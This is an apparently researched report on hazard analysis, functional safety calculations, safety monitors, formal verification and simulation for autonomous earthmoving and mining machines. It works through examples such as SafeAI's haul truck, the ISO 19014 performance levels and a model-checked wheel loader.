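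The standard lets designers choose how to search for hazards. One technique that suits automated systems is system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Many older techniques concentrate on parts that break. In STPA, analysts treat an accident as a loss of control, so they also cover cases in which every part works and the machine still does the wrong thing.

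*A Safety Framework to Assess Autonomous Construction and Mining Equipment* (Brosque and Halder, 2024) gives a worked example for one autonomous haul truck at the test quarry of SafeAI, a California company that fits autonomous controls to existing vehicles. Halder founded and runs SafeAI, and Brosque is a product manager there. The truck carries material from a loading zone, where a person drives the loader, to a dump zone. Its operational design domain is an area bounded by software, not necessarily by a physical fence, with a loose gravel surface, gradients below 15 degrees and a speed limit of 15 mph. The truck works by day and may run in rain, but not on ice, mud or flooded ground. Nobody may be in its path while it is in autonomous mode.

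Analysts first list the losses they will not accept. For SafeAI, these are harm to people, damage to the truck, to other vehicles or objects, or to the environment, and coming dangerously close to any of these. The analysts then identify hazards, the conditions that could lead to a loss, such as the truck not stopping for an obstacle on the haul road.

Next, the analysts check each command in the control system for four ways it could be unsafe. The table gives SafeAI's results for the truck's stop command, alongside an illustrative example for an excavator's swing.

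| How the command can be unsafe | Truck: stop for an obstacle | Excavator: stop the swing |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody and nothing gives it | Truck does not stop | Rear end keeps swinging towards a worker |
| The system gives an unsafe command | Truck accelerates with an obstacle ahead | Arm stops with a full bucket above a truck's cab |
| It comes at the wrong time | Truck stops too late and breaks the minimum distance | Braking starts when the worker is already within the stopping angle |
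| The machine carries it out wrongly, or for the wrong length of time | Truck applies the wrong brake | Swing resumes while the worker is still crouching out of view |

Each unsafe action leads to a requirement. SafeAI's truck must keep at least 20 m from other equipment and obstacles, keep a "safe distance" from vulnerable road users, and obey the site rules.

The analysts then look for causes. SafeAI lists five reasons why the truck might not stop, all in perception, the software that interprets the sensor data. The software may not have checked for stationary objects, or for moving ones. It may have checked but failed to recognise a stationary obstacle, or a moving one. Or it may have recognised the obstacle without recording its position. The analysts turn each cause into a more detailed requirement. Perception must check for, identify and locate objects in the path at between 80 and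 40 m, and the truck must begin a normal stop when it is 20 m from an obstacle. The analysts can repeat this process down to individual algorithms, and every requirement stays linked to the loss it is meant to prevent.

A full analysis would need more than these five causes, because worn brakes, wet gravel or a command that never reaches the brakes can also keep a truck from stopping. Before anyone can test the requirements, they must also specify how small an object the truck must detect, in what weather, and how often it may miss one. The requirements give no figure for the distance to a person on foot, apparently because SafeAI relies on the site rule that keeps people out of the truck's path.

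### Checking the 20-metre rule

The 20 m figure is specific enough to check with a little arithmetic. Brosque and Halder publish no braking data, so the figures for the brakes here are assumptions. The stopping distance is the ground covered before the brakes act plus the ground covered while they act:

distance = v × t + v² / 2a

Here v is the speed, t is the delay and a is the deceleration. The speed limit of 15 mph is 6.7 m/s, so the truck travels 6.7 m during a one-second delay. If it then slows at 2 m/s², it needs another 11.2 m and stops after about 18 m. If it slows at only 1.5 m/s², it needs another 15 m and stops after about 22 m. If an obstacle is 20 m away when the delay begins, the truck stops 2 m short of it in the first case and hits it at about 5 mph in the second.

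Both decelerations seem possible on loose gravel. SafeAI's example of a normal stop uses the retarder, which slows a heavy truck without its main brakes but may not slow a loaded truck quickly on its own.

Slopes make more difference. On a 10% downhill gradient, gravity cancels about 1 m/s² of the braking, and the stronger of the two trucks needs about 29 m to stop. At 15 degrees, gravity accelerates the truck at 2.5 m/s², and the same braking force would not slow it. Real trucks presumably have stronger brakes and go slower on ramps, but the 20 m rule is then valid only for a stated gradient, load, surface and speed.

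The two 20 m requirements also conflict. A truck that starts to stop 20 m from an obstacle will end up much closer than the 20 m it must keep. To stop 20 m away, it would have to react at 38 m with the stronger deceleration and at 42 m with the weaker one. Detection at 40 m is therefore enough only with the stronger deceleration, while detection at 80 m is enough with either. The separation rule must also have an exception for loading, since a loader cannot fill a truck from 20 m away.

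### Failed parts and layers of protection

SafeAI adds two methods. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each component can fail and score each failure for its severity, its likelihood and the chance of detecting it. SafeAI applies FMEA to hardware such as sensors and the drive-by-wire system, through which the computer steers and brakes. If the computer loses power, nothing controls the truck, so the truck is required to detect the loss and stop immediately. The computer can't do this without power, so the truck needs a separate device or brakes that come on automatically when the power fails.

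FMEA is good at finding weaknesses like this one, which analysts might overlook if they thought only about commands. But it is a poor way to find functional insufficiencies, which involve no failed part.

Layers of protection analysis (LOPA) examines the barriers between a hazard and an accident. SafeAI's three barriers are site procedures, a remote stop and the truck's own perception. The procedures include training, marked entrances to the autonomous operating zone and lights that show which mode the truck is in. Switching the truck to autonomous mode takes several steps, so that a single human error can't cause the switch.

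This example uses invented figures to show how the layers combine. Suppose somebody would walk into the truck's path 12 times a year if there were no precautions. The site procedures fail to prevent this one time in ten, the truck fails to detect the person one time in 100, and the person at the remote stop presses it too late or not at all one time in ten. The accident rate is then 12 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0012 a year, or about one accident every 830 years.

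The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently, a condition Brosque and Halder state. If the person at the remote stop watches through the truck's own cameras, dust that hides a worker from the software also hides the worker from that person, and the remote stop adds no protection in that case. The estimate then becomes one accident in about 83 years, although the site nominally still has three layers.

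Automating a truck eliminates the risk of injury to its driver, but Brosque and Halder acknowledge that loader operators, drillers and technical staff still need to enter the zone.

### When stopping makes things worse

An immediate stop is the obvious response to most faults, and usually the right one, but some positions are bad places to stop.

Stopping an autonomous machine can be hazardous, for example on a live haul road or when a full bucket hangs above a truck's cab. An excavator may also stop with a pipe hanging over the people who were about to lay it. Braking a lowering arm sharply can tip the machine. An excavator stopped beside a trench keeps its weight on a wall that may weaken over the following hours.

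Many systems stop a machine that loses radio contact with the control room, since nobody can oversee it. But the same loss can disable the remote stop for machines that are still moving, and the control room's map may no longer show where people are. *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, by Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues, describes a 2021 workshop where nine people from the mining industry looked for hazards around autonomous haul trucks. They pointed out that a worker carrying a portable stop button may be in a radio shadow, where the button does not work.

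Stopping also brings people to the machine. According to the workshop's notes, a truck that has stopped on a slope is not stably parked, so the site has to assess the risk before anyone approaches it. When a truck stops for something it has detected, the controller can't see the obstacle, so someone in the field has to look for it and tell the control room whether the way is clear. The controller then overrides the stop, and the truck travels some distance before its detection works fully again.

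The participants found several ways a restart could go wrong. If more than one truck has stopped, the controller may release the wrong one. One person's word is enough to approve a restart, even if someone else is walking into the area. After many false stops, controllers may no longer expect a real obstacle. False stops therefore make a truck less safe as well as slower, because each one leads to another restart with people nearby.

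A better fallback would suit the machine's position. Just as the haul truck in ISO's example leaves the road before stopping, an excavator could swing clear of the cab, lower its bucket and move back from the edge. But each extra movement depends on sensors and controls that may have just failed. An excavator that has lost its cameras can't check that the ground beneath its bucket is empty. Designers have to work out whether moving or standing still is less risky for each fault and position. If neither is safe enough, the operational design domain has to exclude that combination, for example by forbidding the machine to lift pipe over an occupied trench.

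### Hazards that belong to no single machine

Most sites have several machines. Volvo Construction Equipment's Electric Site is a research quarry where autonomous haulers work with a wheel loader, an excavator and a crusher. The SUCCESS project, a partnership between Volvo, Mälardalen University in Sweden and the assessment company Safety Integrity, used the site to study how to find hazards in a group of cooperating machines. According to the University of York's *Safety assurance of cooperating construction equipment in semi-automated sites (SUCCESS)*, the project started from a concern that engineers may miss critical situations if they analyse each machine separately, as current standards lead them to do.

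Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat (2018) first applied STPA to the quarry in *Can STPA be used for a System-of-Systems?* and found it inadequate in some respects for machines that work together. In *A State-based Extension to STPA for Safety-Critical System-of-Systems*, Baumgart and colleagues (2019) showed that one gap was its failure to identify some dangerous situations that arise when machines change state. They found these situations using Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between circles to show which state each part of a system is in and what has to happen before it can change.

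Such a case is easy to imagine with remote takeover, which the project also studied, according to the University of York. Suppose a person takes control of a hauler in a loading bay from a distance. The fleet software still lists the hauler as automatic, records it as having left on schedule, and sends the next one into the bay. Neither hauler has a fault and the remote driver has done nothing unusual, but there is a danger because two records of the same hauler disagree for a few seconds.

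Searching by hand for hazardous combinations of machine states soon becomes impractical. If each of eight machines can be in any of five states, the site has 5⁸, or 390,625, combinations, and a ninth machine multiplies that by five. Most are harmless or impossible, but analysts still have to establish which ones.

Ul Muram, Javed and Punnekkat (2019) combined two older methods in *System of Systems Hazard Analysis Using HAZOP and FTA*, applying them to the quarry machines individually and then to their joint behaviour. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team applies guide words such as "no", "late" or "reverse" to each intended action, so that "the hauler leaves the bay" becomes "the hauler leaves the bay late". In fault tree analysis (FTA), engineers start from an unwanted event and work backwards through the combinations of causes that could produce it.

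The project also proposed geofences, which are software boundaries that can change as the risk changes, and it checked some of its safety requirements in a simulated copy of the site.

These results show that a widely used method, as one team applied it to one quarry, missed hazards that another method found. An STPA control diagram of the whole site, including the fleet software and the remote drivers, might have caught the missing cases, but only if the analysts had known which handovers to draw. Baumgart and colleagues were also arguing for their own extension, and their results do not show how many hazards it misses.

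### Four methods compared

Hassall and colleagues at the University of Queensland compared methods more directly. In 2021 they held three one-day workshops, each with eight or nine people from the mining industry, covering autonomous haul trucks, an automated underground coal face and a remotely controlled coal plant. Each group spent about 75 minutes on each of four methods, and participants rated the methods from 1 to 5.

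| Method | What the group does | Ease of learning | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification (HAZID) | Discusses unwanted events, their causes and their consequences | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| Failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA), a form of FMEA that ranks failures | Lists how each component or function can fail | 3.63 | 3.70 |
| Strategies Analysis for Enhancing Resilience (SAfER) | Considers how people might guess, copy others, skip steps or follow habit | 3.50 | 3.96 |
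| STPA | Draws who and what controls the system, then examines each command | 3.25 | 3.83 |

The ratings differ little between methods. They come from eight or nine people, and if two of them had scored one point differently, the gap between the highest and lowest effectiveness ratings would have closed. Hassall and colleagues have no ratings from after the haul truck workshop, the one closest to earthmoving. The ratings also measure how effective each method seemed to participants, not how many real hazards it found.

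The groups' written answers are more informative. In the discussion of unwanted events, the haul truck group described a person walking up to a stopped truck just as it moves off. When listing failures, they described workers straying outside the protected area around their vehicle, which the workers can see on the screen inside the vehicle but not on the ground. With SAfER, they described drivers who predict a truck's route from old wheel tracks, or who park in its way because they trust it to stop.

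One STPA hazard analysis covers the command an excavator driver uses to mark a loading bay for the next truck. The excavator may move after the driver has marked the bay, and the software tracks the position of its body but not of its arm and bucket. An autonomous truck could therefore drive into the bucket while following its instructions exactly.

Hassall and colleagues concluded that no single method is enough, and suggested a combination that starts with a diagram of how people and machines interact. The recommendation is sensible, but the evidence for it is modest. They noted that all four methods produced similar information, and no group finished every analysis in the time available. The exercise dealt with an imaginary mine, so it can't replace an assessment of a real one.

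### Whether a list of hazards can ever be complete

A team cannot tell from any of these methods whether it has found every hazard. This objection is serious because people don't build safeguards against hazards they haven't imagined. Participants in Queensland remarked that HAZID relies on past experience, and there is little past experience with autonomous excavators.

Two teams that analyse the same site separately can, in principle, estimate how many hazards they have both missed. Suppose one finds 40 hazards, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The first team has found two thirds of the second team's hazards, so if it is equally good at finding all hazards, its 40 are two thirds of a total of 60. Together the teams have found 50, which leaves about ten. But the estimate assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find and that the teams think independently. Engineers with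 similar training tend to overlook the same things, so the true number of missed hazards is probably higher.

Defenders of hazard analysis reply that its purpose is to produce testable requirements. SafeAI's 20 m rule can be tested because the company specified a distance, a speed and a detection range. Anyone can calculate that these conflict under some conditions, and an engineer can take measurements with the truck on a gravel slope. If a truck later hits something, investigators can trace whether the requirement was missing, wrong or not met.

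The reply gives a good reason to do the analysis, but it does not answer the objection, because a truck can pass every test on the list and still meet a hazard that isn't on it. An analysis can therefore show far more convincingly that a machine is not ready, by finding a serious hazard with no safeguard, than that it is ready. Site owners can reduce the risk of missing a hazard by simplifying the site, since fewer things can happen in a fenced quarry with one route and nobody on foot than on a street where pipe layers and surveyors share the trench.

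Developers write most of the published analyses. Brosque and Halder work for the company whose truck they assess, and Baumgart worked for Volvo. Developers know their machines best, so they can find causes that an outsider would miss, but they have a commercial reason to regard a risk as acceptable. An independent reviewer can correct for this only with access to the whole analysis, including the hazards the developer dismissed. Published examples include only a small part of the analysis. The site's owner also has to do some of the analysis, because a developer's test quarry doesn't have the owner's subcontractors, buried pipes or delivery trucks.

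## Failure-rate calculations and formal proofs for control systems

A hazard analysis produces requirements, such as that an excavator must stop swinging when somebody presses the emergency stop. Engineers then have to show that the machine meets its requirements. They can calculate how often the parts responsible for the stop will fail. For some software, they can also prove that a collision cannot happen within a mathematical model of the machine. Both methods give more definite answers than most evidence about autonomous machines, but to narrower questions.

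### Setting the required performance level

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its control systems working correctly. For earthmoving machines the main standard is ISO 19014, which manufacturers use alongside ISO 13849, the general standard for machinery controls. ISO (2026) published a new edition of ISO 19014 Part 1 on 9 October and withdrew the 2018 edition.

In the draft of that edition, ISO (2025) tells manufacturers to list every control system on the machine and every way each one can fail. A brake, for instance, can fail to apply, fail to release or apply without a command. The manufacturer then rates each failure for severity, exposure and controllability.

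Severity runs from S0, an injury that needs only first aid, to S3, a death. Exposure is the share of time in which the failure would put somebody in danger:

E = A × H × P

A is the largest share of its time that this type of machine spends on the given job. H is the share of the work cycle in which the failure would be hazardous, and P is the share of that time in which somebody is within reach. An exposure below 1% rates E0, one from 1% up to 10% rates E1, and anything higher rates E2.

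Controllability is rated from C0 (high) to C3 (none), depending on whether the operator has another control to use, is aware of the fault and can react in time. If the brakes fail, reaching for the parking brake counts as a natural reaction but dropping the blade to the ground does not, so the blade is rated as giving less controllability.

A chart called a risk graph converts the three ratings into a required performance level from a to e, or a grade below a for which ordinary quality management is enough. The manufacturer repeats this for every scenario and designs the system for the highest resulting level.

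In the draft of Part 5, ISO works through an excavator's swing. A bucket that hits somebody between 1 and 2 m above the ground could kill them, and one that hits lower could injure them permanently. While the excavator moves a pipe or similar object, the bucket spends 7% of the cycle in the potentially fatal band. If the machine works beside traffic with ground crew on both sides, ISO puts P at 14%. The product is 0.98%, so the exposure rates E0 even if the excavator never does any other job.

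That is a very narrow margin. The 14% includes an assumption that ground crew on each side step into the swing radius 5% of the time. At 10%, P rises to about 18%, the exposure becomes 1.3%, and the rating moves up to E1. ISO allows 20 to 50% for busy construction sites. The rating therefore depends partly on a guess about how people behave near the machine, and they may well behave differently around an excavator they expect to stop for them.

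Controllability is hard to apply to autonomous machines because ISO defines it by the operator's timely reactions. Without an operator, the manufacturer can probably claim credit only for an independent automatic system that reacts instead. The levels in Part 5 also assume an ordinary operator's station. ISO requires a new analysis wherever that assumption fails, so a manufacturer that removes the operator can't simply reuse the level for a staffed excavator.

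### One emergency stop, calculated

ISO 13849 assigns each performance level a range of dangerous failures per hour. A failure is dangerous if it prevents the safety function from working, so an emergency stop that trips for no reason does not count.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | One failure in about |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
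| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

Suppose an excavator's emergency stop consists of a button, a relay and a valve that cuts off the hydraulic pilot oil. Each part has a mean time to dangerous failure of 90 years. All three must work, so their failure rates add up, and the whole channel has a mean time of 30 years. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives the rate:

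λ = 1 / (30 × 8,760) = 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

This falls in the range for level b. At a constant failure rate, 49% of channels with a mean time to failure of 30 years would fail within the 20 years that ISO assumes as a machine's service life.

Now add a second channel with its own button contact, relay and valve, so that either channel can stop the machine. A technician tests both once a year and repairs any fault. The chance that one channel fails during a year is about 1 in 30, so the chance that both do is about 1 in 900. Some causes, such as dirty oil, disable both channels at once, and the example assumes that these account for 2% of failures. With β for that share and T for the 8,760 hours between tests, the rate at which the machine loses its emergency stop is roughly:

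(1 − β)²λ²T + βλ = 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.8 × 10⁻⁷ = 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

This falls in the range for level d. The machine now loses its stop about once in 580 years instead of once in 30. Changing the assumptions changes the result:

| Emergency stop | Dangerous failures per hour | Range for level |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ | b |
| Two channels, tested yearly, 2% common cause | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | d |
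| Two channels, tested yearly, 10% common cause | 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ | d |
| Two channels, tested daily, 2% common cause | 7.6 × 10⁻⁸ | e |
| Two channels, never tested in 20 years, 2% common cause | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | c |

With daily tests, nearly all the remaining risk comes from common causes that disable both channels, so testing more often would hardly help. Without the tests, most of the benefit of having a second channel is lost, because the first can fail years before the second without anybody noticing.

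The calculation assumes that parts fail at a constant rate, which is reasonable for electronics but less so for valve seals, which wear out. It also assumes that the annual test finds every dangerous fault. The 2% is another assumption and may be optimistic where both valves use the same oil.

A failure rate in the right range isn't enough to claim a level. In the 2026 final draft of Part 2, ISO also sorts designs into categories. In categories B and 1, a single fault can disable the safety function, though category 1 uses components with a good record. Category 2 adds automatic checks. In categories 3 and 4, the safety function still works after any single fault, and the system must also detect faults, more thoroughly in category 4. For example, a valve that continuously compares two oil pressures and acts on the difference can count as detecting 99% of dangerous failures.

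Hydraulic steering and brakes at level d must have a second oil supply. Brakes that a spring applies when the oil pressure drops meet this requirement.

### When nothing has broken

The emergency stop in the example starts with a person pressing a button. Zhao and colleagues report that on the Baidu excavator, the perception software can also trigger the emergency stop when it detects something unexpected in the work area, such as an animal. The relay and valve may be as reliable as before, but in that case the machine stops only if the software detects the hazard.

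A learned detector can miss a crouching worker while its camera, wiring and computer all work perfectly. The failure-rate calculation leaves out this kind of error, called a functional insufficiency, which can easily matter more than all the failures it includes. If somebody enters the danger zone once in a ten-hour shift and the detector misses one person in 1,000, the machine fails to stop for a person 10⁻⁴ times an hour, about 500 times as often as the two-channel emergency stop breaks.

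The usual remedies don't work well on this kind of failure. A second copy of the same detector will miss the same worker. A different sensor, such as radar, helps only when it detects a worker the camera misses. The annual test can show that the camera produces a picture, but not whether the software would recognise somebody kneeling behind a pipe. The failure rate isn't constant either, since the chance of a miss depends on posture, dust, light and clothing, which vary from site to site.

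Part 2 does not apply to cameras and radars that only inform the operator. If a camera can stop the machine, the calculation must include its hardware, but detection tests are needed to show how well it recognises people. ISO leaves cybersecurity out of Part 4, which covers software, so a low failure rate is not evidence that the machine is protected against an intruder who sends it valid commands.

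### Safety monitors

A safety monitor is a separate, simpler system that can slow or stop the machine whatever the main controller commands, so developers who add one don't have to trust the whole control stack. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Safety for UGVs* describes an early safety monitor for unmanned ground vehicles. The monitor enforces rules that can change with the vehicle's mission and with how close people are. Engineers can test it separately because it is independent of the vehicle's other systems. They first used it on the Autonomous Platform Demonstrator.

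The institute also says the monitor can keep vehicles at a safe distance from people and reduce the need for protective barriers. The design is weakest here because, unlike a fence, a monitor can protect a worker only if a sensor detects the worker. If the monitor relies on the main controller's perception, it fails whenever that perception fails. If it has its own sensor, that sensor must detect everyone the main system misses.

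A simple sensor could stop the machine for any object, without having to recognise people. That could work behind an excavator, where nothing should be within reach of the swinging rear end, but not at the front, because the excavator has to push its bucket into a pile and hold it over a truck.

The quality of the evidence for a monitor therefore depends on which rule it enforces:

| Rule | Input the monitor needs | Evidence for that input |
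|---|---|---|
| Stay above the planned trench floor | Arm angles and the machine's height | Sensor accuracy and failure rates |
| Stay inside the operating zone | The machine's position | Positioning accuracy and failure rates |
| Swing no faster than the brakes can handle | Swing speed and load | Sensor data and braking tests |
| Do not swing towards a person | Positions of everybody nearby | Detection tests |
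| Do not break a buried pipe | Position of the pipe | Drawings and surveys |

Engineers can support the top three rules largely with measurement and failure-rate calculation. A half-degree sensor error at each joint can make the calculated bucket position of a 30-ton excavator wrong by up to 16 cm, so the monitor needs a margin above the trench floor. Checking the bottom two rules requires information about things outside the machine, which duplicating the monitor's electronics does not provide.

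The monitor also has to stop the machine safely. *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion* (Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated 30-ton excavator with a supervisory program that checks every 10 milliseconds whether the current movement still has permission. When the program stopped a loaded swing abruptly, the swing drive peaked at 102% of its nominal torque limit, compared with 74% for a planned, gradual stop. The simulated machine stood still while the software calculated the gradual stop, whereas a real one would keep swinging.

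People can defeat a monitor too, as when controllers in mines override a truck's obstacle stop. ISO's 2025 draft of Part 2 would require any control that mutes a safety function to meet the same performance level as the function itself, so the override would have to be as reliable as the stop. That requirement would not prevent a controller from releasing the wrong truck by mistake.

### Turning a limit into a guarantee

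A monitor that stops the machine only at a boundary acts too late, because the bucket needs room to slow down. A control barrier function is a mathematical way of making the bucket slow down in time. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) present such functions in *Control Barrier Functions* as a way to verify and enforce safety.

Let g be the gap between the bucket and a boundary, such as the edge of a truck's cab plus a margin. The controller may command whatever it likes as long as the gap shrinks no faster than a fixed multiple of its current size:

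dg/dt ≥ −αg

The bucket's approach speed may not exceed α times the remaining gap. If α is 0.5 per second, the bucket may approach at up to 2 m/s from 4 m away, but only 0.5 m/s from 1 m away. Under this limit, the gap after time t is at least g₀e^(−αt), where g₀ is the starting gap, so it never reaches zero. If the controller commands a faster approach, software replaces the command with the closest one that obeys the limit.

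The two-line proof holds for any controller, learned or not, but it assumes that the machine does exactly what the software commands and that the gap is known perfectly. Lee and Brell-Cokcan measured hydraulic response delays of 0.1 to 0.4 seconds on a demolition machine. A bucket moving at 2 m/s travels 0.2 to 0.8 m in that time. The margin has to cover this distance, along with errors in the bucket's position and, if the boundary is around a person, errors in the person's position. *Control Barrier Functions with Audio Risk Awareness for Robot Safe Navigation* (2026) applies the method to robots on construction sites and uses sound as a source of information about risk.

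### What model checking proved about a wheel loader

Engineers can also try to prove that a machine's route-planning software is correct. A model checker is a program that tests whether a stated property holds in every state a model can reach. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) points out that there can be too many states to search.

Researchers at Mälardalen University in Sweden applied the method to an industrial prototype of an autonomous wheel loader that carries rock between a stone pile and a crusher. The existing prototype had no collision avoidance (Gu, Marinescu and colleagues, 2018, *Formal Verification of an Autonomous Wheel Loader by Model Checking*). The researchers modelled a control system that first plans a route around fixed obstacles. When something moves into the way, a second algorithm steers the loader as if it and the obstacle were magnets repelling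 each other.

The model has 12 parts that run side by side with their own clocks, 11 for the control system and one for a moving obstacle. The model checker UPPAAL searched it and confirmed that:

- the loader always reaches the crusher and returns to the pile;
- it never occupies the same point as the fixed obstacle or the moving one;
- it freezes within a set time if a message about obstacles or about its own position gets lost;
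- it finishes the round trip within the deadline of 2,200 time units.

The proof that the loader avoids the moving obstacle took 6.3 seconds and involved 125,941 states. No test programme could cover every possible sequence of events as this proof does.

But the proof applies only to the model, which Gu and colleagues built by hand from diagrams of the system and which is much simpler than a quarry. The map is a grid of 16 by 16 points. The loader moves only along the grid lines or diagonally, and the moving obstacle takes up a single point. UPPAAL handles only whole numbers, so the team had to simplify the steering forces. The model assumes perfect detection up to three cells away, so the proof leaves out the hardest problem of a real site. The property about the moving obstacle also requires only that it and the loader are never at the same point at the same time. On its own, that would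 allow them to swap places between two steps, which in a quarry would be a head-on collision.

The proof also assumes that the obstacle follows a preset path. When the team let it move freely, UPPAAL found that the loader could collide with it, or that the two could move back and forth along the same line forever, even though the design had passed every check with the preset path. This may be the study's most useful result, since the team found the flaws before anyone was put at risk. They suggested steering the loader to pass behind the obstacle.

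More realistic models quickly become unmanageably large. Adding one moving obstacle raised the number of states from 14,191 to 227,646 in the proof that the loader reaches the crusher. The loader and one obstacle can occupy 65,536 combinations of grid points, and a second obstacle would raise that to 16.8 million, before counting speeds and clocks.

The group then verified route planning separately from driving, and modelled the driving with continuous movement instead of grid steps, in *Towards a Two-layer Framework for Verifying Autonomous Vehicles* (Gu, Marinescu and colleagues, 2019). They check such models with a statistical version of UPPAAL, which estimates from sampled runs the probability that a property holds. If 300 random runs contain no collision, the chance of a collision per run is probably below 1%. That is weaker than a proof and far too weak for a machine that makes hundreds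 of trips a week. To limit the number of states when verifying several vehicles at once, Gu combined model checking with reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) in *Automatic Model Generation and Scalable Verification for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020).

In *Tool Orchestration for modeling verification and analysis of collaborating autonomous machines*, Mrvaljević (2020) modelled Volvo's Electric Site to evaluate the safety and performance of its machines working together. Mrvaljević was at the same university and had a supervisor from Volvo Construction Equipment.

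### The dispute over learned controllers

All of these proofs concern planners with hand-written rules. Many developers are instead moving towards learned controllers, and a few, such as Bedrock, train a single model to handle everything from perception to motion.

The main argument for trained controllers is that nobody can write good rules for ground that the sensors can't see into. A force limit that suits sand makes a controller scrape uselessly at stiff clay. An engineer can add rules for clay, wet clay and clay with stones in it, but there will always be ground that the rules don't cover. A controller trained on many kinds of digging can adjust to how the bucket responds, much as an operator does. Work on hydraulic control gives the argument some support, since a network learned to move an excavator's bucket precisely after 40 minutes of practice.

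Critics reply that nobody can check a controller without first stating what it should do. The wheel loader's planner has a start, a goal and a list of forbidden points, so it is easy to write a property such as "never at the obstacle's point". For a model that turns camera images into joystick commands, the matching property would have to define a person in terms of pixels. It is also infeasible to check every possible image, because even a picture of 100 by 100 black or white dots has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. Each time the developer retrains the model, its behaviour may change in situations that nobody thought to test again.

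The critics are right about checking, but the two designs differ less than it seems. Most control stacks with separate maps and planners also use learned software to detect people, so they have the same gap in checking where it matters most. Written rules don't guarantee safety either, as the loader's collision shows, but UPPAAL could find that collision because it had rules to search.

If a monitor reliably keeps the bucket above the trench floor, the machine inside its zone and the swing within what the brakes can handle, then for those limits there is fairly little reason to insist on a readable controller. The evidence for the monitor also remains valid when the developer retrains the model, as long as the monitor and the machine's brakes stay the same.

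The monitor doesn't guarantee that the machine will detect a worker, because both kinds of controller need learned perception for this, and the monitor may need it too. The monitor also can't make a poor controller useful. A controller that keeps running into the limits will keep stopping, and someone may have to come to the machine to restart it each time.

A planner produces the whole path of a swing before the machine moves, so a monitor can reject a path that would take a full bucket over the truck's cab. A controller without a planned path may output only a few commands at a time, as the learned digging controller on the scaled excavator does. Its monitor has to allow for the most dangerous commands that could follow and keep enough room to stop at every moment, which slows the machine. The monitor also has to act before the bucket reaches a position where stopping is dangerous. A developer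 can make that easier by having the learned model output a short planned path for the monitor to check.

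## Training and testing machines in simulation

A controller that learns by trial and error fails thousands of times, and a 12-ton excavator can tip over or break something when it fails. Developers therefore do most of this training in simulation. They also use simulation to test machines in situations too dangerous to stage.

A simulator used for safety testing has to give correct results, because the tests may never be repeated with real equipment. The requirement is looser for training, where the simulator only has to produce a controller that works, and engineers can check that on a real machine.

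### How simulators model the ground

Engineers can simulate the steel parts of an excavator fairly easily, but soil is much harder to simulate. They model it with formulas, particles or a mixture of the two.

An *analytical model* calculates the force on the bucket from a formula, usually the wedge equation. This takes very little computation. In *Towards Learning Boulder Excavation with Hydraulic Excavators*, thousands of simulated excavators dug at the same time, each in soil of randomly chosen strength. But Servin, Berglund and Nystedt (2020), in *A multiscale model of terrain dynamics for real-time earthmoving simulation*, point out that the wedge equation holds only for steady movement. It also gives the moving soil no momentum and does not describe where the soil goes.

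A *particle model* represents the soil as thousands of separate bodies, usually spheres, and calculates how they push and rub against one another. Real grains are far too small and numerous to simulate individually, so developers use spheres of 10 to 100 mm and adjust their friction and stickiness until the whole pile behaves like the real soil. Smaller particles require much more computation. In one set of simulated gravel piles, halving the particle size from 100 to 50 mm increased the computation about 41 times, because it raised the number of particles from 55,000 to 450,000, doubled the rounds of calculation per time step, and required two and a half times as many steps.

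A *hybrid model* uses particles only where the soil is moving. The simulator stores the resting ground as a grid, predicts the wedge that the bucket will break loose, and turns it into particles. It then treats the wedge as a single solid body when it calculates the force on the machine, which smooths out errors from the coarse particles. Servin and colleagues compared their hybrid with a detailed particle model. The digging forces and soil movements agreed to within 10 to 25%, and the hybrid ran more than 1,000 times faster.

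*RoboField* (2026) saves computation when simulating an excavator bucket by using 25 mm particles near the point of contact and 50 mm particles elsewhere. In a separate test with a worm-like robot, it simulated only a window of ground that moved with the robot. This cut the running time by 44% and changed the robot's path by about a third of a millimetre.

Both comparisons test one simulation against another. They can show that a shortcut adds little error, but if the detailed model has the wrong physics, the fast one will have the same error.

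### How far simulated digging is from real digging

*Examining the simulation-to-reality gap of a wheel loader digging in deformable terrain* (Aoshima and Servin, 2023) provides the most direct measurements of that gap. Aoshima works for the manufacturer Komatsu, and Servin works at Umeå University in Sweden and at Algoryx, which makes the simulation software they used.

A driver filled the bucket of a 15-tonne Komatsu loader from a pile of crushed gravel while instruments recorded the loader's forces, speeds and position 100 times a second. Aoshima and Servin picked three loadings in which the driver used different techniques and replayed the same movements in eight simulators. Four simulators used only particles and four were hybrids, with particle or grid sizes from 50 to 400 mm.

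Averaged over the bucket's path, the speed, the forces, the load and the work, the simulators were about 10% off. The finest particle model ran about 10,000 times slower than real time, so a ten-second loading took more than a day on a desktop processor. The hybrid with 200 mm cells ran in real time and was about as accurate. Its results for load and work were:

| Loading | Measured load | Error in simulated load | Measured work | Error in simulated work |
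|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bucket driven deep along the ground | 3.46 t | 0% | 209 kJ | −7% |
| Boom raised during the push | 2.70 t | +13% | 127 kJ | 0% |
| Shallow pass 25 cm above the ground | 2.10 t | +20% | 112 kJ | −20% |

The average error for the shallow pass was only 11%, but the simulated loader picked up more gravel with less work than the real one, so its work per tonne was about a third lower. A low average error can therefore hide a large error in the measurement that matters for a particular decision.

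In two of the three loadings, the simulated lift and tilt forces were furthest from the measured ones when the bucket broke out of the pile. An engineer checking whether a loader might tip would need the simulated peak forces at that moment to be accurate.

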